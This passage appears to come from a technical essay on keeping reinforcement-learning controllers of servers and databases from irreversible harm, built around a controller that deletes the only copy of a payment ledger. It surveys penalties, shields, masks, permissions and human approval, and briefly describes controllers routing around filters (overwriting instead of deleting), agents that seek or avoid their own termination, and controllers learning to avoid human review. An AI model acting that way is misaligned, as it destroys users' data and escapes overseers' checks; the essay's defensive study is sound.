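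The position of the range can matter as much as its width. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, because all policies gain equally, but it can if one policy stops the rewards altogether. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works, including which actions would end its existence. In the agent's calculations, ceasing to exist is equivalent to receiving 0 forever. They proved that the agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if rewards are always negative. Moving the range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses its behaviour.

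A designer could easily do this to the ledger controller by accident. Suppose the designer counts costs instead of benefits by subtracting 2 from every reward. An hour of ordinary service now earns −1, and the hour of the deletion earns 0. If a failed service also earns 2 less, or −2 an hour, the controller's choices stay the same. But if the program that calculates the rewards runs on the failed service and stops with it, the controller receives nothing more, which counts as 0. Failure then scores better than ordinary service. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999, which protected the ledger before, now makes the deletion more attractive by about 9,300.

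### The cost of a wide range

The main objection to setting a penalty as large as a billion, even if larger penalties are safe in theory, is that the controller also has to learn its ordinary work, where differences in reward are small.

UCB1, a standard rule for bandit problems, makes the cost easy to calculate. In each round, it adds a bonus to the average reward of every action and takes the action with the highest total. If rewards lie in a range of width R, the bonus is

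R × √(2 ln n / m)

where n is the number of rounds so far and m is the number of times the rule has tried that action. The bonus represents uncertainty, so it shrinks as trials accumulate. If an action's average reward is Δ below the best, UCB1 tries it at most about

8R² ln n / Δ²

times on average, plus a small constant. With R = 2 and Δ = 0.5, this comes to about 1,160 trials in a year of hourly choices. If the designer widens the range 100-fold to make room for a penalty, the difference between the two actions becomes 100 times smaller relative to the range, and the bound rises 10,000-fold to about 11.6 million. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. A range from −1,290 to 2 would multiply it by about 417,000.

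Rules that also measure how much each action's rewards vary can need fewer trials. For actions with steady rewards, the number of trials grows in proportion to the reward range instead of its square. But a wide range still makes some extra trials unavoidable. If rewards can fall to −200, a loss that happens once in 400 trials lowers an action's average by 0.5, and a few dozen good results cannot rule out such a loss.

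A larger penalty hardly changes how often UCB1 takes the harmful action, because the exploration bonus grows in proportion to the penalty. Suppose one action out of ten causes an immediate loss, which an operator then repairs, and the other nine earn the same ordinary reward. In a year of hourly choices, UCB1 takes the harmful action about 14 times, whether the penalty is 1,000 or a million.

Large penalties can also disturb what a neural network has learned about routine work. Many networks learn by reducing the squared difference between an estimate and its target, so one error of 1,290 counts as much as about 1.7 million errors of 1. Because the estimates share weights, learning from a single failure can change the estimates for routine work too.

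Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, measured the effect of penalty size in a task close to server management. Their learner defended a simulated company network against an intruder. It received penalties of 0.1 or 1 when the intruder took over a machine, depending on the machine's importance, and 10 when the intruder disrupted the main server. Restoring a machine cost the defender 1, because it interrupts the people who use it. They trained 15 defenders for each set of penalties and scored them all on the original scale over 100 steps, so a score closer to zero is better:

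| Penalties used in training | Intruder who knows the network | Intruder who has to explore it |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 1, 10) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by ten | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by ten | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the two larger ones multiplied by ten | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Against the intruder who knew the network, none of the changes significantly affected the final score, though the two sets of larger penalties sped up learning at first. Against the other intruder, two of the changes made the score much worse. Dividing every penalty by ten doesn't change the best policy, so the worse score must come from the learning process.

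Raising only the two larger penalties changes which policy is best, and is the change a worried designer would be most likely to make. It led to much worse protection against one of the two intruders, even though it made the penalty for the worst outcome heavier. It also raised the penalty for restoring a machine from 10 to 100 times the smallest penalty, which may have made the defenders slower to repair minor damage.

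### Clipping and rescaling

When DeepMind trained deep Q-networks to play Atari games in 2013, it replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, a practice called reward clipping. Bates and colleagues explain that this let the same settings work for games with very different scores and limited the size of the errors from which the network learned.

A network trained in this way can't distinguish a small loss from a catastrophe. Suppose a deletion has a 90% chance of freeing disk space, for a reward of 1, and a 10% chance of destroying data, for a penalty of 1,000. On average, it loses about 99. Clipping reduces the penalty to 1, so the deletion appears to gain 0.8 on average. In the ledger example, clipping would happen to help, because it would cut the reward for the hour of the deletion from 2 to 1, and the controller would gain nothing by deleting.

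Later methods keep the sizes of rewards but change the scale on which the network learns. DeepMind's Pop-Art (2016) uses a running average and spread of the network's targets to rescale those targets to a standard size. This prevents huge errors, but when one target is in the thousands, the differences between routine actions become very small on the new scale.

Other methods compress large values with a function similar to a square root, so that 10,000 becomes about 99 while small values change little. This preserves the order of outcomes but distorts averages. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 is an average loss of 100. If the network averages the compressed values and then converts the result back, it estimates the loss at about 3. Compression therefore makes learning easier but understates rare disasters, which are the reason for a large penalty.

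### A wide range in a pessimistic learner

UCB1 uses optimistic estimates for actions it has rarely tried, so a wider reward range makes it explore more. A learner that uses pessimistic estimates explores less when the range is wider. This is why the idealised learner that Ebtekar and Cohen describe, whose model allows for a reward of −L, avoids unfamiliar actions. Squeezing the real rewards into the top of the range would produce the same caution. For example, setting L to 99 is equivalent to keeping all real rewards within the top hundredth of the range that the model allows.

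The protection becomes expensive when the danger is hard to describe. To guarantee that the learner won't be the first to cause a certain event, L has to be at least

2^(K + c)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and c is a fixed constant. Every extra bit doubles L. If it takes 20 more bits to specify "somebody deletes the only copy of the payment ledger" than "somebody deletes a directory", L has to be about a million times larger.

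As L grows, the learner hands control to its mentors more readily, and the guarantee that it will eventually match the best of them weakens. The learner also can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it may never discover a harmless improvement that no mentor has tried. A wide reward range can therefore prevent the first disaster, but only with a pessimistic model and a mentor who already knows how to act safely.

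### Infinite penalties and absolute prohibitions

Making the penalty infinite does not remove the need to calculate a threshold, because nearly every action carries some risk. Restarting a process might have a one in a billion chance of corrupting the ledger, and doing nothing might let the disk fill up and corrupt it too. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, makes an action's average return minus infinity. These actions then all have the same value, and the controller has no basis for choosing among them.

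Learning would fail as well. If the controller restarted a process just before the ledger failure, the update would lower the estimate for the restart to minus infinity. No later success could raise it, so the controller would never choose that harmless and useful action again.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a more workable kind of prohibition, based on moral theories in which some acts are wrong whatever good they might do. The system gives each action two scores, one for the duties it is likely to break and one for the value it is likely to produce. It compares actions by duty first and considers value only to break ties. On its own, this would have the same fault as an infinite penalty, since the slightest difference in risk would outweigh any benefit. Barrington therefore has the system round the expected breach of duty to the nearest multiple of some number before comparing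 actions.

Suppose losing the ledger counts as −1 and the system rounds to the nearest thousandth. A restart with a one in a million chance of losing the ledger rounds to zero, so the system may restart the process whenever that is useful. Deleting one of the fifty unidentified directories has a one in fifty chance of losing the ledger and scores −0.02. No amount of disk space can justify that deletion as long as some other action rounds to zero. The score also depends on severity, so a one in 10,000 risk of losing one ledger rounds to zero, but the same risk of losing a hundred ledgers does not.

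Risks that each round to zero can still add up. A controller that takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of losing the ledger, has about a 63 per cent chance of losing it. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the system uses up its allowance of risk. The controller would then need to keep a running total of the risks it has taken and estimate each one reasonably accurately.

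Rounding small risks to zero also faces a philosophical objection, which Barrington illustrates with an example. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he knew which chamber was in place, he should not pull the trigger in either case. But if a 1 per cent risk of killing rounds to zero, he should pull it when he doesn't know. Under standard decision theory, this pattern is irrational. Barrington accepts it, arguing that Ronnie's uncertainty makes the risk small enough to be permissible while the possible benefit remains.

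The practical difficulty for a database controller is how to train such a system, and Barrington describes two methods. One adds a second module that vetoes unacceptable risks, which limits the controller's actions without changing its rewards. The other punishes a risky act even when it turns out well. If a painkiller had a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient, an ordinary learner would find out that it was a bad choice by sometimes killing patients. Barrington's learner would be punished each time it prescribed the drug, even when the headache went away. Similarly, a designer could penalise the controller for deleting any unidentified directory, even one that turned out to be empty.

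This is a better use of a penalty than waiting for the service to fail, because the penalty comes at once and does not depend on luck. But somebody must estimate the risk beforehand. Barrington notes that learners ordinarily learn risks from how often bad outcomes happen, and a controller that learned the risk to ledgers this way would have to lose many of them.

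## Limiting which actions the controller may take

An action filter can prevent the first deletion by a controller that explores at random, which rewards can't do. The filter sits outside the learned policy and passes, alters or blocks each action before the managed system carries it out. It applies the same check to random actions as to those the policy chooses. However, someone has to know which actions are dangerous, or at least how to find out.

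### The filters in the VMware design

Nag and colleagues explain their filters with a command that divides a server's disk into two partitions. The action is a list of five items: the server's identifier, its network address, the partition command, the disk's identifier and the share of the disk that one partition receives. The operating system accepts any share from 0 to 1. Suppose operators have discovered a bug that can make later commands crash the server if either partition is too small. The filter then replaces any share outside set limits with the nearest limit. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, for example, a random request for 0.01 becomes 0.05, and the controller can still try any share between the limits.

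This filter needs only two numbers, but someone must already have found the bug. It also checks only the partition sizes, and repartitioning a disk that is in use can destroy its files even if both partitions end up large enough. In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diemert and Weber (2022) consider a change safe only if neither the new configuration nor the steps leading to it are hazardous. They also allow limits that depend on one another, so that one setting has to stay above a certain value only when another is high. A designer could use such a limit to allow repartitioning only when the disk is empty.

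Nag and colleagues' other type of filter acts on the predicted result of an action. A prediction module uses the proposed action and the current measurements to estimate what the measurements will be afterwards. In their example, if one predicted measurement is too high, the filter keeps halving a number in the action until it falls below a maximum. If either of two other predicted measurements is zero, the filter cancels the action.

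The design arranges filters in stacks. The controller identifies the type of each action and sends the action to the stack for that type, where each filter works on the output of the one before. If any filter cancels the action, the remaining filters in the stack don't run. One stack can also pass its output to another, so a general stack for all disk commands can come before one for partitioning.

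After a cancellation, the controller removes the action from its list for that step and picks again from the rest. It repeats this until an action is not cancelled, the list is empty, or the new pick is much less probable under its policy than the first one. In the last two cases it sends an empty action, so the managed system does nothing.

### Blocking an action in one state only

Action 8 in Nag and colleagues' plot is valuable in state 2 and harmful in state 7. A filter that examines only the command must treat both cases the same, whereas one that examines the predicted result can treat them differently because the prediction also depends on the current measurements.

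Suppose the measurements in the ledger example include the number of copies of each directory's contents, and a filter cancels any deletion predicted to leave none. Deleting the only copy of the ledger would leave none, so the filter cancels that command. Once the company has copied the ledger to another machine, the same command would leave one copy, so the filter allows it.

This works only because the designer chose the right measurement. If the module predicted only response times and error rates, it would correctly predict normal values for the hour after the deletion. The filter would then allow the deletion, because the module predicts only the next set of measurements and the service fails 720 hours later.

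### Shields that plan ahead

A shield can block an action whose harm comes much later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build one automatically from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". The model lists what could happen after each action. It doesn't need probabilities or details irrelevant to safety, but it must include every possible event that affects safety.

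A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome remains in that set.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. To reduce wear, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds after each change. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The program derived the 93-litre limit from the rules in less than a second.

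This kind of planning deals with the supercritical states that Hans and colleagues describe, from which no policy can guarantee safety. It would also protect the ledger if the model included the facts that the service will need the ledger and that no action can restore it once it is deleted. Deleting the ledger would then take the system out of the safe set immediately, even though the failure is thirty days away.

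Planning ahead also makes the empty action less important. Doing nothing is not safe when a disk is filling up, so a filter that falls back on the empty action may allow a different failure. Suppose the disk fills by at most 1 per cent an hour and extra storage takes five hours to arrive. A shield with these figures in its model would make the controller order storage once the disk was 94 per cent full, because with another hour's delay the disk might fill up before the storage arrived. As long as its model is correct, a shield never lets the controller reach a state in which no safe action is left.

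Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model, but argue that this is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state. If the model describes the ledger's directory as old output, the shield will allow the deletion. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) instead infers the model while the controller runs. This saves the designer work, but experience provides no direct evidence about a deletion that has not yet happened.

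### Sandboxing with a proof

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, also check whether the model is right. They first give a computer-checked proof that a set of actions is safe in a system that obeys the model's equations. While the learner runs, one monitor checks whether each proposed action is in that set, and another checks whether the system's latest change matches the equations. As long as the changes match, the learner may choose only verified actions, and Fulton and Platzer prove that it stays safe during and after learning.

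If the observed change does not fit the equations, the proof no longer applies, and the learner is allowed to take any action. Fulton and Platzer designed the method for physical systems such as cars, where the verified actions may be the wrong ones once the model has failed. In their preliminary experiments with a simulated cruise control, rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that fit the model reduced the number of unsafe states. For a database controller, it seems better to do the opposite and remove access to deletion when the system behaves unexpectedly, until somebody has found out why.

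Neither default would save the ledger if the model wrongly described the ledger's directory as unneeded. Everything the monitor observed for thirty days after the deletion would be consistent with the model.

### Masks and permissions

A mask removes forbidden actions from the available choices before the policy picks one. It needs a list of the forbidden actions for every state, but no prediction. In a neural network that gives each action a score and converts the scores to probabilities, the designer replaces the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each have a probability of 0.25. Masking one reduces its probability to practically zero and raises the other three to about 0.33 each.

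Permissions work at a lower level. The operating system or database refuses any command that the controller's account has no right to run, whatever the policy or the filters do. The administrator must either know which data to protect or deny access to everything the controller has no known need to change. Permissions are coarser than a shield, since they usually depend on who gives the command and what it affects, not on conditions such as whether a backup finished last night. But they still work if the filter program crashes or contains a mistake.

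### Confirmation and delayed deletion

Asking a person to confirm each dangerous action requires less knowledge in advance. The designer only has to decide which actions need confirmation, and the person can investigate each case when it comes up. Confirmation helps only if the person learns something that the controller doesn't know. The designer of the ledger controller would probably have approved a request to delete a directory of old output, believing that was what the directory held. The designer would have been much more likely to refuse if the request had included the fact that the directory held the only copy of a file named "ledger".

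A holding area keeps each deleted directory out of reach of other programs for a set period before the system erases it. Like the month-long block on an unidentified directory, this tests whether any program needs the contents, and an operator can put them back if one does.

The period has to be longer than the longest gap between uses. For the ledger, fourteen days would be too short, but sixty days would leave time to restore the directory after the service failed. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how often programs use their data, but not which directory contains the ledger.

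Delayed deletion has drawbacks. Moving a directory to a holding area on the same disk frees no space, so the company needs storage elsewhere. The law may require the company to erase some personal data before the delay ends, which calls for a separate procedure. The controller must also have no permission to empty the holding area, or it could still destroy the ledger by moving it there and then emptying the area.

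Some designers leave deletion off the list of actions. *Using RL-based Agent to Detect and Remediate ETL Pipeline Failures* (Benzon, 2026) describes a controller that repairs failed data-processing jobs. It can retry a job, convert data to the expected format, roll back a change, quarantine the output, refer the case to a person or only record it. If the learned policy proposes too passive a response to a critical case, such as only recording it, a separate safety check refers the case to a person. Further learning can change how the controller chooses among its permitted actions, but it can't add new ones.

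### What a blocked action should earn

The designer has to decide what reward, if any, the controller receives for choosing an action that is blocked. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for a shield that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The controller can receive a penalty for the unsafe action, or it can count the safe action's reward as the reward for the unsafe one.

In the ledger example, routine work has an estimate of 100. Suppose the controller chooses to delete the ledger and the shield restarts a process instead, which earns the usual reward of 1. If the controller credits that reward to deletion, the estimate for deletion moves towards 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100, the same as for routine work, so the controller doesn't learn to avoid choosing it. If somebody later switched off the shield, and the controller broke ties at random, it would delete the ledger in about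 one hour out of ten.

With a penalty of 1, the estimate moves towards −1 + 99, or 98, and the controller stops requesting the deletion except when it explores. Any reward below 1 for the request is enough, because a blocked deletion never brings the extra reward for disk space. A penalty for the eventual failure, by contrast, had to exceed 1,290. The penalty for a request also arrives in the same hour as the request.

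Nag and colleagues state that an empty action generally earns 0, and their design uses a special update for actions that the filters remove. In the ledger example, a reward of 0 would be a sufficient penalty because it is below the usual 1. But suppose the designer uses negative rewards, so that an hour of ordinary service earns −1. A reward of 0 for a blocked action is then higher than anything the controller can earn by working. The controller would learn to request forbidden actions every hour, and the server would do nothing. The reward for a blocked action therefore has to be below the reward for routine work, whatever the reward range.

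A penalty can also make a controller too cautious. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding walls and another moving robot. The robot learned the best path only when it ranked its top three moves, the shield chose the highest-ranked safe one, and the rejected moves carried no penalty. With penalties, it learned a worse path.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay on after training under both options. A controller that receives penalties may still have unsafe actions in its final policy, and one that receives the replacement action's reward was never penalized for choosing them.

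### Masking compared with penalties

A masked action earns no reward because the controller can't select it. Huang and Ontañón show that training leaves the action's score unchanged, so the controller learns neither to prefer nor to avoid it. They compared masking with penalties in µRTS, a simple strategy game in which the learner earned points by sending a worker to gather resources.

In each step the learner had to name the square with the unit it wanted to command. Usually only two squares held a suitable unit, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest, so a random choice on the largest map was valid about once in 290 attempts. The mask removed invalid choices of unit and of attack target, though other parts of a command could still be wrong. The other learners could choose any square and received 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for an invalid action. Huang and Ontañón trained each version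 for 500,000 steps and averaged the results over four runs. In the table, the scores are average points per game:

| Map | With mask | Best result without mask, any penalty | Trained with mask, tested without | Invalid units chosen per game after removing mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

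On the three larger maps, learners with penalties mostly stopped choosing invalid units but hardly gathered anything. Learners with the heaviest penalty had an average score of 0 even on the smallest map. Learners with the mask found their first reward within 0.08 per cent of the training time on every map, while those without it needed between 1.6 and 3.4 per cent on the 10 × 10 map.

Masking therefore made learning much easier, but it did not teach the learner to avoid the masked actions. Without the mask, the learner chose an invalid unit up to 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. The game ignored these choices, so the experiment measured wasted effort. On a server where the masked actions were deletions, each one could have destroyed something.

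If a masked controller runs for a year without deleting anything important, that record is evidence about the mask. It doesn't show that the mask is no longer necessary, because the controller never had the chance to choose a masked action.

### Tests on computer systems

Researchers have tested limits on learning controllers for databases, servers and networks, but they have mostly measured poor performance rather than destruction. Zhang, Tan and colleagues came closest to measuring damage in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (2022), because they also counted system failures. Their program, OnlineTune, adjusts 40 settings of a running MySQL database every three minutes. They call a configuration unsafe if the database performs worse than it would under the default settings.

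OnlineTune predicts the performance of each candidate configuration along with the uncertainty of the prediction. It accepts a candidate only if

μ − βσ > τ

Here μ (mu) is the predicted performance, σ (sigma) is the uncertainty, β (beta) sets the degree of caution and τ (tau) is the default performance. Even a pessimistic estimate therefore has to beat the default. The program also applies hand-written rules from an existing tuning tool and searches mainly near the best configuration found so far.

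In tests with changing workloads over 400 intervals, 22 to 98 per cent of the configurations that earlier methods recommended were unsafe. OnlineTune made 91.0 to 99.5 per cent fewer unsafe recommendations and caused no system failures, while the earlier methods caused several. In a separate trial, two of the earlier methods made the database hang by assigning it more memory than the machine had. Zhang and colleagues did not measure data loss, and none of the 40 settings was a command to delete data.

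*SCOPE* (Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller designed to keep electrical power below a limit. The controller chose among 1,920 hardware configurations, which differed in settings such as processor speed and number of cores, while twelve data-processing applications ran. It started from a configuration the user knew to be safe and tried only configurations close to the last safe one. The share of measurements above the power limit was 3.6 to 54 times lower than with the other methods that adjusted the hardware during a run. The applications also ran 1.07 to 9.5 times as fast as under the alternatives designed to respect the limit. When the controller predicts that no nearby configuration is safe, it picks the least risky one. This is reasonable for power, because briefly exceeding the limit usually does little harm, but a controller should not delete the least risky of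 several directories when none is safe to delete.

The most recent of these tests is described in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026). It used a program called REGUARD, which searches for network conditions in which a learned controller does badly but a conventional method would do well. The researchers applied it to three controllers: one chooses the quality of streamed video, one sets the rate at which a computer sends data, and one distributes jobs among servers. REGUARD found conditions in which these controllers performed 43 to 64 per cent worse than was achievable.

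In one case, the job controller sent 76 per cent of jobs to a single slow server, although at least one fast server was idle 98 per cent of the time. REGUARD compares such decisions with those of the better method and derives simple rules from the differences. The rules apply only when the current measurements match a risky pattern.

Hè and colleagues report that the rules reduced the worst gaps by 79 to 85 per cent, though their detailed results for the job controller imply about 73 per cent after the first round. The rules did not worsen performance under normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on the difficult conditions usually did. These results all concern slow or inefficient service. REGUARD also needs a simulator or emulator in which bad decisions do no harm, and a conventional method that does better.

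Benzon's tests on synthetic incidents compared a learned policy with a fixed policy written by hand. The two resolved the same share of incidents, to within 0.19 percentage points. The fixed policy resolved 15.6 percentage points more than random choice from the same list of actions. Most of the reliability therefore came from sensible rules and a well-chosen description of each incident, and learning added nothing measurable.

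### Incomplete lists

Lists of forbidden actions are hard to complete because there may be millions of combinations of state and action, and a designer will forbid only those somebody has thought of. When Zhang and colleagues tested OnlineTune with only its hand-written rules, it made many more unsafe recommendations than with only its statistical model, because the rules covered only a small part of the unsafe cases.

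The rules did prevent one of the model's errors. A MySQL setting limits how many tasks can run at once, but a value of 0 means no limit. The model predicted similar effects for neighbouring values, so it was likely to select values such as 1, which made the database perform worse. A rule against values below half the number of processors prevented this. Statistical models are likely to make the same mistake about directories with similar names.

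The usual remedy for an incomplete list of forbidden actions is to list the allowed actions instead and block everything else. An action that nobody thought of is then blocked, and the designer can add it after checking it. But a list of allowed deletions may also be wrong. The designer of the ledger controller might well have misunderstood what the directory held and put it on the list. Requiring a recent check of a directory's contents, or a tested copy, is safer than relying on what somebody remembers about it.

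### Other commands with the same effect

A filter that blocks the delete command may not protect the ledger. The controller could overwrite the file with an empty one, format the disk, or move the directory to a temporary folder that another program clears every night. If the ledger is encrypted, deleting the key makes it unreadable. A controller with ten fixed actions may have few ways to destroy the ledger, but a language-model agent that writes its own commands has many.

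The controller can get around the filter without intending to. If overwriting a file also frees disk space, and only deletion is blocked, ordinary learning from rewards will favour overwriting.

Protecting the data is therefore better than forbidding particular commands. Giving the controller's account read-only access to the ledger prevents both deletion and overwriting. The account must also lack the right to format the disk, remove the whole volume or change its own permissions. Keeping a copy under a different account, which the controller can't reach, protects against ways of destroying the data that the administrator has overlooked. Engineers can also search in a sandbox for sequences of allowed commands that leave the data missing, much as REGUARD searches for bad network conditions.

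### Wrong predictions

Filters that rely on predictions fail when conditions change. Kim and colleagues found hardware configurations that kept one application below the power limit, then used them for another application, which exceeded the limit 32 times. Even the same application exceeded it 20 times when it processed different data of the same size. SCOPE therefore measures continually and switches to another configuration as soon as a measurement exceeds the limit. This works because the excess is visible within seconds and the controller can reverse it.

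A rule that limits deletion can fail if it relies on out-of-date information. Suppose a database has three copies, and a filter allows the controller to delete a copy as long as the inventory lists another. If the inventory updates only at night, the filter will allow the controller to delete all three copies in one afternoon. The filter should count the copies itself immediately before each deletion, and block any other deletion of the same data until that one has finished.

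A margin for uncertainty, like the one in OnlineTune, helps only when the model's uncertainty is realistic, not when the model is confidently wrong, as with the ledger. If the prediction can't be trusted and the loss would be irreparable, delaying deletion is better protection because it leaves time to discover the mistake.

### Blocking work that the system needs

A limit strict enough to stop every harmful deletion will usually stop useful ones too, and operators may switch off a limit that gets in their way. OnlineTune can correct an overly strict rule automatically. If a hand-written rule repeatedly rejects configurations that the statistical model recommends, the program tries one of them anyway. If enough of these trials turn out well, it relaxes the rule permanently.

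This is sensible for database settings, since a bad trial only slows the service for a few minutes, but it would be disastrous for deletion. OnlineTune judges each trial after three minutes, while the payment service fails 30 days after the ledger is lost. The trial would therefore count as a success and bring the program closer to relaxing the rule that had protected the ledger.

People should therefore decide when to relax limits on deletion, after reviewing what the filter has blocked. They can also make the limits less of a burden by letting the controller freely move directories to a holding area, which takes them out of use without destroying them, and reserving strict checks for permanent erasure. REGUARD's rules show that protection need not reduce ordinary performance if it applies only in risky states, though a risky deletion is harder to recognise than an overloaded server.

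### Approval by habit

In Benzon's tests, the safety check reduced the share of incidents the controller handled alone by about 15 percentage points. That was its purpose, but each referral takes someone's time, and people who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them.

The number of requests depends on how the controller learns from refusals. Suppose training in a simulator has taught the ledger controller that deletion is its best action, and refusals don't change its estimates. With ε at 0.1, it will ask to delete the ledger in 91 hours out of 100, or about 22 times a day. If the administrator approves one request in a thousand by mistake, the chance of losing the ledger within thirty days is about 48 per cent. If each refusal counts as a small penalty, the controller soon asks only when it explores, about seven times in thirty days, and the chance falls to about 0.7 per cent.

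Too strong a penalty for asking would teach the controller to avoid human review even when review is the right response. Benzon warns that this would happen if a controller were rewarded only for avoiding referrals. The penalty should therefore apply only to requests that a person refuses.

A system can also ask for confirmation only when an action can't be undone, and show in each request when a program last read the data and how many tested copies exist. A second approver adds less protection if both people rely on the same description. If each independently missed one bad request in a hundred, both would miss only one in 10,000. But if the request describes the ledger as old output and neither person opens the directory, both will probably make the same mistake.

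## How a controller can learn that deletion is harmful without deleting

A filter protects the ledger only if somebody knows, or can find out, that the directory is needed. A controller can get some of this knowledge from records, people and simulations, or by making small changes to a policy that already works. None of these methods requires it to delete anything that matters, but each can lead it to wrongly treat deletion as safe.

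### Records of another policy at work

In *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation* (2006), Tesauro, Jong and colleagues trained a controller at IBM on records from a small data centre. Eight servers ran two simulated trading websites and a batch of long calculations, and a central program reallocated the servers every five seconds. Each website's reward ranged from 50 for fast responses to −150 for slow ones.

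An earlier version learned on the running system and chose a random allocation 10 per cent of the time. The random choices did little harm in such a simple system, but the researchers expected them to do more in complex ones. In the new version, a conventional policy based on queueing theory made every decision while the system recorded states, actions and rewards. The researchers then trained a neural network to estimate action values, using 10,000 to 20,000 passes through the recording, and used its estimates to allocate the servers.

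The trained networks earned 10 to 31 per cent more than the queueing policies that had produced their recordings. When a reassigned server took 4.5 seconds to become available, their lead over the best queueing policies rose from 10 per cent to 16 per cent in one type of traffic and from 12 per cent to 28 per cent in another. Part of the gain came from moving servers less often. Each move temporarily reduced earnings, an effect that appeared in the recordings but not in the queueing formulas.

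The controller therefore improved on the recorded policy without taking any random actions. But its actions were numbers of servers, so the network could estimate the value of four servers from recordings of three and five. In the ledger example, the recording contains only the nine routine actions, and none is similar enough to deletion to provide such an estimate. The network still produces a value for deletion, which depends partly on its random initial weights. If routine work is worth 100 and the estimate for deletion happens to be 103, the controller deletes the ledger at the first opportunity. It is safer to allow only actions that the recording contains in similar states.

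Recordings that do contain deletions can mislead in another way. Suppose administrators deleted 1,000 directories of old output without causing a failure. They looked inside each directory first, but the recording shows only the deletions. It therefore doesn't show that a controller would get the same results by deleting without looking.

Long delays between action and reward are a further problem. Tesauro and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its value. They recommend the method for tasks where rewards follow actions immediately or after a moderate delay. They also think general use will probably require adding some exploratory actions to the recorded policy, which would again risk trying destructive actions.

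Records without deletions are more useful to a controller that can reason from a model of the system. Saunders and colleagues give the example of chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. Suppose the records show that the service reads the ledger every 720 hours and stops whenever it can't read a file it needs. If the controller's model also includes the fact that programs can't read deleted files, the controller can infer that deleting the ledger would stop the service at its next read, without any example of a deletion. Such a model has to represent files and the programs that use them, not just load and response times.

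### Small changes to a policy that already works

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) point out that a controller exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as such. Their method starts from a policy that is safe but could be better. The learner first imitates this policy and stores examples of states with the actions taken in them. It then adds a little random noise to those actions to look for improvements.

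A state counts as known if its distance from the nearest stored example is below a threshold. In an unknown state, the learner returns control to the original policy, which leads it back to familiar conditions. García and Fernández applied the method to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and running a simulated business. The risk depends on the amount of noise. The helicopter never crashes or improves without noise, but with a lot of it, the helicopter may crash or find a much better way to fly.

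The method needs actions that can vary in size, such as tilting a helicopter, and deleting a directory isn't one of them. The distance measure also fails for the ledger, because load and response times are the same an hour after the deletion as before it. The state therefore counts as known, so the original policy doesn't take over, and it couldn't restore the ledger if it did.

Hans and colleagues also keep a safe policy in reserve, but they judge each action before taking it. Their controller estimates the lowest single reward that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the backup policy. It explores only actions for which this estimate is high enough. The backup can be the plant's existing controller, or the learner can derive one from recorded data with the equation

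Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is a possible next state and r is the reward for getting there. The value of an action is the worst reward that can follow it, assuming the controller makes every later choice to keep that worst reward as high as possible.

This measure suits the ledger better than the return does because it isn't discounted. The lowest reward after the deletion is 0, and the lowest after routine work is 1, however long the delay. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore rule out the deletion if the estimates were right.

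In the gas-turbine simulation, the controller started from a safe state and tried every action it judged safe at each distance from that state before moving one step further away. It caused no fatal transitions in either of two experiments, and it gathered enough data to learn policies with an average reward between 1.13 and 1.17, out of a possible 1.17. One experiment used a backup policy that was learned from only 324 recorded steps and was less safe than it could have been. As a result, the controller rejected some harmless actions and explored a smaller area.

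The turbine's hum builds up gradually, and the falling rewards help the controller estimate what lies beyond the states it has visited. The payment service's reward stays at 1 until it drops to 0, so the controller gets no such warning. If the service has an occasional one-hour outage for unrelated reasons, the lowest future reward is 0 whatever the controller does, and the measure no longer distinguishes deletion from routine work. Hans and colleagues list chance events, systems with many measurements and errors in the safety estimates among their open questions.

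### A person who blocks disasters

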